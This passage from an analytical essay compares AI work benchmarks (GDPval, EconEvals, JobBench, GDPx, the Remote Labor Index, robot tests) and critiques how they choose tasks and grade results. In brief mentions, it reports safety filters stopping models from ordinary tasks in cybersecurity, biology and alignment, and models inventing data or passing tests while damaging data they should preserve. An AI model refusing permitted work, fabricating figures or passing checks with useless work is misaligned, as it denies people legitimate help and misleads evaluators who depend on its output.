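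The problem extended beyond that task. Hua and colleagues examined the test code for all 25 public tasks of the same type and found that in 13 of them, a system could alter data it was supposed to preserve and still pass. Their analysis of GDPval covers only one task, so it illustrates a limit on GDPval scores without showing how common the problem is there. The APEX-SWE result is stronger and shows that useless work can pass the test even when the task is realistic.

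### Why so many benchmarks are about coding

Software engineering meets these requirements better than almost any other work. The instructions and the code are already in text, much of the code is public, and a program can often check the result. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, looked at 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to occupations and activities in O*NET, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked.

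Computing and mathematics dominate the results of Wang and colleagues' study, the source of the figures in the first section. Wan and colleagues give those figures as 39.7% of benchmarking effort and 3.5% of US jobs, but Wang and colleagues put the field's share of employment at 7.6%. The lower figure seems more plausible, because Wang and colleagues' chart shows 5.2 million workers in the field, according to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, and total US employment is roughly 150 million. The field's share of benchmarking effort is about eleven times its share of jobs using the lower figure, and about five times using the higher one.

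The difficulty of testing physical work does not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Yet management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and law 0.3%. The benchmarks also mostly test a few activities, especially getting information and working with computers. They include little interaction with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

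Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to methodological convenience, and their coverage figures support that explanation. GDPval, the broadest benchmark in the study, covers 47.8% of the occupational domains in their classification, while all 43 benchmarks together cover only 56.5%. The other 42 benchmarks add tens of thousands of tasks but little breadth, because most of those tasks test the same kinds of work again.

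Testing so much coding has some justification, because software can do work in many other fields and a system that programs well may be useful to an accountant or a biologist. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to those fields. This objection is decisive for measuring task coverage, since an evaluator who wants to know whether a system can do accounting has to test it on accounting.

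### Covering every occupation with synthetic tasks

To cover a broad range of work, Wan and colleagues had AI write most of the questions in their set of evaluations, EconEvals. EconEvals has questions for all 1,016 occupations in O*NET and for every detailed work activity.

Wan and colleagues first tried to use real questions. They collected about 4.5 million conversations that people had agreed to make public, and used language models to match them to work activities. After removing homework, jokes and other unsuitable material, they had at least 50 questions for just 143 of the activities, or 6.9%. They estimate that a search costing 300 times as much would raise this to at most 38.6%. For the remaining activities, people either do not use chatbots much or do not share the conversations.

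To fill the gap, they had GPT-5-mini play a worker in each occupation. An interviewer asked the simulated worker for a prompt that had saved 90% to 100% of the time on a task. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then checked that someone in the occupation would really do this and that the prompt contained enough information to answer. If the prompt failed either check, the process started again with a smaller time saving. The second check excludes requests that depend on knowledge from outside the prompt, as GDPval does.

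Wan and colleagues estimate that their questions for 43 occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval. They calculated the GDPval figure by multiplying the number of reviews by an assumed 109 minutes per review and the typical wage in each occupation. They have only low to medium confidence in the figure, but it leaves out the time experts spent writing the tasks, so the true cost was probably higher.

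The cheap synthetic questions in EconEvals rank models in a broadly similar order to the expensive expert questions in GDPval. Across the 43 occupations that the two benchmarks share, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. EconEvals also predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did in most comparisons. But a rank correlation only compares orderings, so it can be high even if models appear able to do most of a job on one benchmark and very little of it on the other. EconEvals may therefore be a reasonable way to compare models, but the correlation doesn't justify using it to estimate how much work they can do.

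"All 1,016 occupations" also describes only the questions. Wan and colleagues published benchmark scores for 163 work activities, about 8% of the total, and for the 43 occupations from GDPval.

The ten models that Wan and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old, and some expensive models were left out to save money. An AI judge scored each answer by comparing it with one from o3-mini. In 35 of the 37 activities with a clear winner, first place went to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, ahead of much better-known systems like o3. This makes uncritical agreement between models a real concern, because gpt-oss-120b may have given the best answers, but the judge may also have favored its style.

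The estimate from the first section, that models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations, also comes from EconEvals. "Substantial" means at least 25% of the time a task takes. For each step of a task, the simulated workers used a chatbot's answer to a sample prompt to judge the time saved, and Wan and colleagues used the median of three runs for each task.

Going through the steps lowered the estimates. For example, a standard rating method estimated that AI would save 80% to 100% of the time spent taking restaurant reservations. The simulated worker's estimate was below 25%, because a chatbot without access to the booking system can't update a waiting list or call a customer. Across all occupations, the standard method would have given 69% instead of 47%.

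Anthropic's data show little or no use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with substantial estimated savings. Workers may be missing opportunities, as Wan and colleagues suggest, or the simulated workers' estimates may be too high, since no real worker checked them. We can't tell which from the data, so the 47% is better treated as a hypothesis about where AI could help than as a measurement of what it can do.

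### Tasks that workers want to hand over

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, object to choosing tasks by economic value, which they think frames AI as a replacement for workers. Their benchmark starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 and ranked them by total wages, so economic value still played a part. They then removed duties that were not digital or that they could not evaluate. The final benchmark has 130 tasks in 35 occupations.

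Asking workers what they want to hand over can change which part of a job gets tested. Reporters, for instance, wanted to hand over fact-checking against source material. Li and colleagues contrast this with a GDPval task in which the system edits a story from sources that someone has already assembled. In the JobBench task, the system has to compare water-quality data from different years with official guidance, work out which communities are at high risk and prepare material for publication.

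The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench's tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, although it had equalled or beaten the human expert in 83% of GDPval comparisons. JobBench's messier source files probably explain part of the difference, since scores rose by 26 to 31 points on an easier set of tasks with fewer conflicts between sources. The grading also differs. JobBench gives credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step is correct, while a GDPval deliverable can contain mistakes and still beat the human one.

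JobBench is a good test of whether AI can help with the work people most want to be rid of. It is less suitable for measuring how general a system is, because people are also paid for work they enjoy or want to control. Li and colleagues also warn against using the results to decide whether AI can replace workers.

### Eleven high-value fields

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reject the idea of representing the whole economy. In *GDPx*, they call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make profitable use of the most capable models. They chose 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, software engineering and AI research. They deliberately left out government and real estate, the two largest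 sectors on GDPval's list.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard has 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. The scores for Opus 5.5 and Astra understate their abilities, because safety filters sometimes stopped them from working on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended).

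Kan and colleagues wanted tasks at the limit of what current models can do, and they discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that models solve less than 20% of the time. A low score is therefore partly a result of how they chose the tasks, and it does not mean that AI can do only 12% of the work in these fields. Li and colleagues did the opposite for JobBench, keeping a task only if AI systems, over repeated attempts, had between them met more than 90% of its scoring criteria.

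Choosing difficult tasks helps compare the best models, since a test they all pass can't rank them. But the resulting score is useless as an estimate of coverage, which has to include routine work in proportion to how much of it there is. Nearly every model scored exactly zero on GDPx's legal tasks. Lawyers also spend time on standard contracts and routine letters, and a zero on the hardest legal problems doesn't show whether AI can write those.

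## Why physical and in-person work is left out, and what that does to the score

GDPval, JobBench and the other benchmarks described so far test work done at a computer, so they leave out tasks such as lifting a patient, repairing a boiler or calming a classroom. Their scores therefore cover only part of the economy, and the size of that part depends on which tasks evaluators count as computer work.

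### How evaluators decide what is digital

OpenAI filtered work for GDPval by occupation, using the 60% threshold mentioned in the previous section. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-4o label every O*NET task as digital or non-digital, then weighted the tasks by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency to calculate each occupation's digital share. They checked the results against an established economic classification of tasks. Digital work increased with nonroutine cognitive content and decreased with routine and manual content, so the labels are probably broadly right.

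GDPval's scores are less reliable for single occupations. GDPval leaves out an occupation whose tasks are 59% digital, including those digital tasks, but keeps one at 61% without testing any of its manual work. Registered nurses are among the 44 occupations it keeps, so the rule classes nursing as mostly digital, although nurses do much of their work in person.

Other researchers asked GPT-4o similar questions and got quite different results. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept a task if GPT-4o judged that the occupation mainly uses computers and that a worker could finish the task on one, and if workers do it more than monthly. This left 2,131 of O*NET's 18,796 tasks. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used a similar filter without the monthly condition and kept 10,131 tasks, though its researchers noticed that GPT-4o had wrongly excluded some occupations, including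 nursing. The monthly condition explains some of the gap between the totals, but GPT-4o also kept nursing in one study and excluded it in another, so the label depends on how researchers ask for it.

Some benchmarks deliberately cover only digital work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam around work that people do with software, and left out sectors whose core work is not meaningfully digital. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that people deliver online.

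### Why evaluators avoid robots

OpenAI lists the lack of manual work as a limitation of GDPval's first version but does not explain why it was left out. Robotics research suggests some practical reasons. A software benchmark can run thousands of attempts at once, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes tests on real robots as slow and hard to scale, and reports that unsafe movements damaged equipment in the team's own tests. The team ran its main evaluation in simulation instead.

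Robots also have no common platform. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's score depended as much on the robot's body and controls as on the model. When language models directly controlled a simulated arm's movements, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a separate neural network already trained to move the arm. It is hard to say which result measures the model's ability.

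Another view is that general intelligence is cognitive, so a test of it doesn't need to include physical tasks. The "Levels of AGI" framework, for instance, treats physical ability as adding to a system's generality but not as a requirement for AGI.

### How much the score shrinks

Let *d* be the share of all work that is digital, *c* the system's coverage of digital work, and *p* its coverage of everything else. Then:

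Coverage of all work = d × c + (1 − d) × p

*d* is hard to find. Official US statistics record telework, which is related but not the same. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 22.4% of people at work in 2025 teleworked for at least some of their hours, and 10.5% for all of them. The Bureau's *People who teleworked or worked at home for pay* gives an average of 26.5 hours of telework a week for those who teleworked. If everyone at work averaged 38 hours a week, telework made up about 16% of all hours. This underestimates digital work, because many people use a computer all day in an office.

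The figure is higher by wages, since people in GDPval's occupations earn $3 trillion, or about 29% of US wages if the total is about $10.5 trillion. That includes nurses' pay for manual work but leaves out every digital occupation not on OpenAI's list. A simple count of O*NET tasks gives an even higher figure, because 10,131 tasks, or 54% of the total, passed the looser filter.

The table shows how each estimate changes a score of 80% on digital work. It assumes that the benchmark represents digital work fairly, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt.

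| Estimate of digital work | Digital share | Coverage if the system does no other work | Coverage if it does 10% of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours teleworked | 16% | 13% | 21% |
| Wages in GDPval's occupations | 29% | 23% | 30% |
| O*NET tasks that pass the looser filter | 54% | 43% | 48% |

The digital share of work affects whether a system that does only digital work could meet the "most" in OpenAI's definition of AGI. If digital work is 16% or 29% of the total, even a system that did all of it perfectly would fall far short of half. If it is 54%, the system would need to do about 93% of digital work to reach half.

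### In-person work that is not manual

Benchmarks also mostly leave out teaching, negotiating, supervising and comforting people, even though these tasks need little or no physical skill. They are hard to test because the test has to involve other people. A negotiation needs somebody on the other side, and a lesson's effect on a pupil may not show for months.

Researchers don't always separate in-person work from manual work. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) gives a task the lowest score if it requires significant physical manipulation, embodied presence, or complex social and emotional processing. A plumber's repair and a counsellor's session with a grieving client could get the same score for unrelated reasons. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) has a better scheme, with one scale from mental to physical and another from individual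 to collaborative. The literature it reviews mostly finds that negotiation, empathy and coordination remain difficult for AI, though some recent work suggests that even complex interactive jobs are at risk of automation.

The distinction changes the score. In the five-task economy from the first section, suppose the 30 hours of bedside nursing consist of 15 hours of physical care, 9 of talking with patients and families, and 6 of keeping records. If an evaluator labels the whole job physical, 50 of the economy's 100 hours are digital. Counting the record-keeping as digital raises this to 56. If patients will also accept the conversations through a screen, a system without a body could in principle do 65 hours.

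Some of those conversations need someone in the room, for example to notice that a patient is hiding pain. But a tutor can teach by video and a buyer can negotiate by email, so evaluators could test much of this work now with human participants and no robot.

### Knowing about a job and doing it

Researchers can also include physical occupations without a robot by writing questions about them. For *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) created 480 questions about 116 occupations from all 21 major groups in their version of the US occupational classification. For each occupation, they listed trusted publishers, such as regulators and licensing bodies, then used AI to extract facts from the publishers' documents and turn those facts into questions with six possible answers. One question is how a veterinarian should limit exposure to anaesthetic gas while operating on a large animal. The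 correct answer is to keep the concentration at or below 2 parts per million over one hour.

The best of the 15 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly without looking anything up. Leading models got about 78% to 80% in healthcare and 44% to 46% in installation, maintenance and repair, the group that includes mechanics. They did even worse in office and administrative support, at 36% to 43%, so the physical nature of repair work doesn't fully explain its low score.

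None of this measures how much of a nurse's or mechanic's work a model can do. A model may state the limit for anaesthetic gas correctly without being able to fit the mask, find the leak or hold the animal still. Krishnan and colleagues describe ORQA as a test of documented knowledge "rather than overall occupational capability". The scores for single occupations are also unreliable, because there are only about four questions for each. GPT-5.4 scored zero for actuaries, who do desk work, as well as for sheet metal workers.

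ORQA ranks models in nearly the same order as GDPval, with a correlation of 0.90. This is not evidence that GDPval's results extend to sheet metal work, because both benchmarks can rank the same model first even if no model can bend a sheet of metal.

### What robot evaluations found in 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found in *Where Autonomy Works* that autonomous robots were already in commercial use for delivering food, inspecting infrastructure and picking items in warehouses. Most other handling and assembly remained in the laboratory, and few demonstrations showed a robot working with new objects or in new places. Most of the commercial robots were built for one purpose, so they provide little evidence of how general any single system is.

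General-purpose models became much better at controlling robots in September, with GPT-6 Astra. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* that when independent evaluators gave the model a robot arm, it placed a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but solved a precision puzzle only twice.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in 2,100 simulated attempts at the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, more than any of the 40 specialised systems on the public leaderboard, but only 4% on tasks that need precision. In one task, the robot has to play a tile that matches its opponent's. Astra could pick out the right tile but failed all 50 attempts, while the best specialised system succeeded 90% of the time.

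Astra does much better on RoboDojo when it can study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps, reaching a success rate of 81.9% in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026). Both kinds of help are harder to provide outside a simulation. Demonstrations on real robots are expensive to collect, and safety and mechanical limits prevent a robot from retrying until it succeeds.

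Simulation can also hide how slow a model is. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) describes a 30-second locomotion run that took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each. The researchers paused the simulated physics during these calls, for a total of about two and three-quarter hours, but a real robot would have fallen over while waiting for the model to respond.

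GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, improved on these results. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. Astra's average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

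Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher.

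Cost is a further obstacle. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots, and that each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model use. Half an hour of the cleaner's time in the five-task economy costs $7.50. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues for a year, the best system will complete about nine in ten of those tasks for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but even at the slower pace, *p* will not stay fixed for long.

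None of these results can supply a value for *p* today. The evaluators did not choose tasks to match the mix of physical work people are paid to do, so a 61% success rate on ten tasks does not mean that AI can do 61% of manual work.

### Whether physical skill belongs in a measure of generality

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Picking up a cup feels easy because people don't notice how much their brains are doing.

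If Moravec was right, leaving out physical work removes much of what is hardest for machines, so the score makes them look more general than they are. The robot evaluations give this argument some support, because many of Astra's failures had more to do with judgement than with hardware. It knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block, left a refrigerator open, and often could not tell whether it had finished a task.

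Physical and cognitive skill can also improve at different rates. Playground found that models with better coding scores usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 language models. But GPT-6.2 Astra was far better with robots than its coding scores predicted, while Gemini 4 Carbon improved greatly at coding and only modestly with robots. An evaluator who tested only digital work would have missed both exceptions.

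The main argument for leaving physical work out is that a physical test measures the body as well as the mind. A lawyer who becomes paralysed can do fewer kinds of paid work but is no less intelligent, and Berman and colleagues showed how much a model's score depends on which robot it controls. Evaluators could reduce this problem by comparing the model with a person who operates the same robot remotely, through the same cameras and controls.

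The objection is a good argument against making physical skill a condition of general intelligence, but a much weaker one against including physical work in economic task coverage, which is supposed to measure how much paid work a system can do. If a system can't turn a hospital patient, a person still has to do it, whether the system failed because of its reasoning or because it has no arms. An evaluator who tests only computer work can still produce a useful number, but should call it coverage of digital work.

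## Blind expert comparison of AI and human work

Most office work can't be graded against a set of correct answers. A program can check whether code runs, but judging a care plan or a sales forecast takes someone who knows the job. GDPval, from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, therefore use people to compare AI work with a professional's work on the same task. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval but only 1.7% on the RLI.

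### How GDPval's experts grade

The human grades cover GDPval's 220 public tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional professionals as graders for each occupation. Each grader reviewed the request and reference files, then compared two or more deliverables without being told who or what produced them. One deliverable was the human expert's and the rest came from AI models. The grader ranked them and wrote a detailed justification. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

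Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the AI deliverable wins or ties. Because ties count as successes, a model as good as the expert should score above 50%, by half the share of ties. For example, if two equally good accountants do the same tasks and graders call a tie 20% of the time, each accountant wins 40% of comparisons and scores 60%.

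To measure how far graders agree, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value *H*: 1 if the grader preferred the AI deliverable, 0 for the human one and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable:

Agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Opposite verdicts count as no agreement, and a tie paired with a preference counts as half. The experts' average agreement was 70.8%, which is less than halfway from the 50% that two people tossing coins would score to perfect agreement. They agreed most about the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's, so agreement about the best models must have been below the average.

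### What 71% agreement does to a win rate

A simplified case without ties shows the effect. Assume that one deliverable really is better on every task, and that each grader picks it with probability *q*. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

This gives a *q* of about 0.82. If the AI deliverable is really better on a share *t* of the tasks, its expected win rate is:

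Win rate = 0.82t + 0.18(1 − t) = 0.18 + 0.64t

Graders' mistakes pull scores towards 50%. A model that is really better on 80% of tasks would score 69%, and one that is better on 20% would score 31%. A model that is better on every task would score 82%.

At a score of 50%, graders' mistakes cancel out, so the score is about right but hard to interpret. The model might be clearly better than the professional on half the tasks and clearly worse on the rest, or its work might be so close to the professional's on every task that graders are mostly guessing. The difference matters to an employer, who in the first case could give the model the tasks it does better and keep the rest. Agreement between graders near 100% would suggest the first explanation, and agreement near 50% the second. Agreement of 71% probably reflects a mixture of the two.

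The simple model also fits another result fairly well. It predicts that if other experts re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 lost, roughly a quarter of the new ratings will put GPT-5's work ahead, and when Patwardhan and colleagues tried this, about 23% did. The model fits less well at low win rates. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, below the model's minimum of 18%. Graders evidently make fewer mistakes when the AI's work is obviously worse.

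The number of tasks also limits precision. At a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if all nine comparisons on a task were independent, and nearly 7 if they always gave the same result. The real margin is somewhere in between, so a gap of a point or two between models is very weak evidence that one is better.

### GDPval's results

Patwardhan and colleagues first tested seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables beating or tying the experts' work. They write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't follow from 47.6% unless they counted tasks differently. GPT-5 scored 39.0% and o3 35.2%, although the definition given for these two figures counts only wins. OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly over time.

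When Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 lost, the graders' most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. All of the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

Claude's lead owed a lot to its particularly good layout and document formatting. It had the highest win rate for every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. GPT-5, which came second overall, was more accurate, so an employer who cared more about correct figures than attractive slides might reasonably have preferred it.

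Later models did much better, and GPT-5.4 reached the 83% (wins and ties) mentioned in the section on choosing tasks. OpenAI gave no score for GPT-6 Astra at its launch.

If the experts still agreed only 71% of the time, the highest possible score in the simple model would be about 83%. Ties may explain part of a score that high, or graders may agree more about newer work. Either way, GDPval in its present form probably has little room left to distinguish the best models. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human deliverables with work from increasingly strong models. That would keep the comparisons informative, but the score would no longer show how AI compares with people.

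### How blind the comparison was

Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content of the deliverables unchanged. They acknowledge that graders may still have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Recognizing the AI's work could bias graders' scores in either direction. A lawyer who distrusts AI might look harder for mistakes in a memo that sounds like ChatGPT, and one who is impressed by AI might be lenient. To help detect this bias, researchers could ask graders which deliverable they thought was the AI's, then compare the AI's win rates among those who guessed right and those who guessed wrong. Removing the stylistic clues would be worse, since style is part of what clients pay for.

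The models also had different tools. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to use a new feature for creating files. They gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code, with extra software installed. The differences between companies' scores therefore partly reflect the products built around the models.

An experiment with GPT-5 gives some idea of how much presentation affects win rates. More than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long general prompt telling the model to convert every page to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix what it found. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

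The prompt also included instructions to check for correctness and avoid padding, so formatting may not explain the whole gain. But the prompt did not make GPT-5 more skilled at accounting or nursing. The five-point gain is also nearly half the gap between GPT-5 and o4-mini, an older and smaller model that scored 29.1%.

Some of this preference for good formatting is legitimate, since a manager can't show a client slides with half the text missing, however good the analysis. But polish can also lead graders to miss a mistake, especially one they could find only by redoing a calculation. Experts who spend over an hour on a comparison are less likely to miss such mistakes than people who glance at two answers, but a win rate doesn't show how often they do.

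### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, asked whether AI could complete whole freelance projects. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The 358 freelancers they recruited had each done an average of 89 earlier jobs. After filtering, 240 projects remained, which had taken more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

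Each project includes the client's brief, any input files and the professional's deliverable. Typical projects include an animated advertisement, a 3D model of a ring, a floor plan and a web game. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers could not train models on them.

The graders are trained workers and subject experts. They know which deliverable is the human one, so this comparison isn't blind. They study the brief and the professional's work, then give the AI deliverable one of three ratings:

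- **1:** It does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
- **2:** It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- **3:** It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with a detailed list of criteria for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They told graders to allow the AI the same minor flaws and omissions that the client had accepted from the freelancer.

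Grading takes 11.4 minutes on average, far less than for GDPval, even though the projects are longer. Most of the early AI work had glaring faults, and graders could stop as soon as they found one that made it unusable. As AI improves, graders will have to look harder. In a recent architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

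Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between graders, compared with 71% for GDPval, but graders will usually agree when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects without looking at them would agree 95% of the time. Agreement fell to 56.9%, compared with 33% by chance, when graders had the harder task of saying which of two AI deliverables was closer to completing a project.

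The checks on mistakes were also uneven. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every AI success, but checked only a random sample of 50 projects for work that graders had wrongly failed. They found none, which means with 95% confidence that the error rate was no higher than 5.8%. That limit is more than twice the best score at the time, so the true automation rate could in principle have been about 8%.

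### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best system in October 2025 was Manus, an AI agent that completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Those six were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2% of the total value, or $1,720 of $143,991. Across all systems, the successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data, such as sound effects for a retro video game, logos and interactive charts. The failures included a video that ran eight seconds instead of eight minutes and childlike drawings made of simple shapes. Graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%.

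By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

The first published figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher. The newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported it as 16.1% in early July. The figure probably changed because the first test was incomplete. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have given 14.6%. Both percentages imply 35 successes, out of 218 and 240 projects respectively. The revised 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, which would fit if evaluators later ran the remaining projects and Fable 5 completed three of them.

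The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% since October reflects better conditions for the models as well as improvement in the models themselves. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard describes the original budget as at most $30 per project. In July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. These conditions make the index a fairer test of what AI can do.

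In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9% two months earlier. For the same comparison, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives scores of about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's table did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

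| Model | Score published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

The leaderboard has no confidence intervals, so the table adds approximate ones that treat the projects as a random sample of similar work. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

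It is less clear who graded Fable 5.2. Vonk describes every result in the table as Anthropic's own measurement, but the Center for AI Safety says that Scale Labs runs the RLI's manual evaluations. All four November scores correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which suggests that the models attempted all of them. Because nearly all the projects are private, Anthropic presumably needed the benchmark's owners to run the test or supply the material. The grader's identity matters because a lenient grader could raise the automation rate considerably, and the next section describes how much an AI grader raised it.

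### Why the two measures differ so much

The cleanest comparison is for GPT-5, which both groups tested within months of each other. It scored 39.0% on GDPval, about 23 times its 1.7% on the RLI.

The kind of work is probably the main reason. GDPval is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. The RLI has many projects in video, animation, 3D modelling, architecture and audio, where the agent must use specialised software and check the result by eye or ear. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would reveal little. As with GDPx, this exclusion lowers the estimate of how much of the work AI can do.

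The RLI's projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks. But length can't explain much of the gap, because the newer models' success rates on the RLI did not fall as projects got longer, which the section on task length discusses.

The RLI's standard is in one respect lower than GDPval's, because work can pass if a reasonable client would accept it, even if it is worse than the human's. Suppose an AI system drafts ten contracts, of which four are better than the lawyer's, four are slightly worse but usable, and two are unusable. The system's win rate on GDPval would be 40%. On the RLI, the four slightly worse contracts could also pass, because a reasonable client might accept them, so the automation rate could be as high as 80%. In many of the GDPval comparisons that GPT-5 lost, experts rated its work as acceptable but not as good as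 the human's.

The RLI penalizes serious flaws more than GDPval does. In GDPval, a seriously flawed deliverable can still win if the human's is worse. In the RLI, a client who orders a floor plan and matching 3D views can't use the set if the house changes shape from one view to the next. Such flaws are more likely in large projects with many files.

Grader disagreement also widens the gap. A GDPval score averages individual verdicts, so each mistaken preference for a bad AI deliverable raises it. The RLI's majority vote removes most isolated mistakes, and Mazeika and colleagues checked the remaining successes by hand. GDPval's method therefore gives a weak model a noticeably higher score than the RLI's, even if the two groups of graders are equally competent.

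The graders knew which work was human, which may also have lowered the RLI scores. Their training covered common AI faults, such as unreadable text in images. This helps them find real problems but may make them suspicious. Measuring the size of this effect would require some graders to judge the same projects blind.

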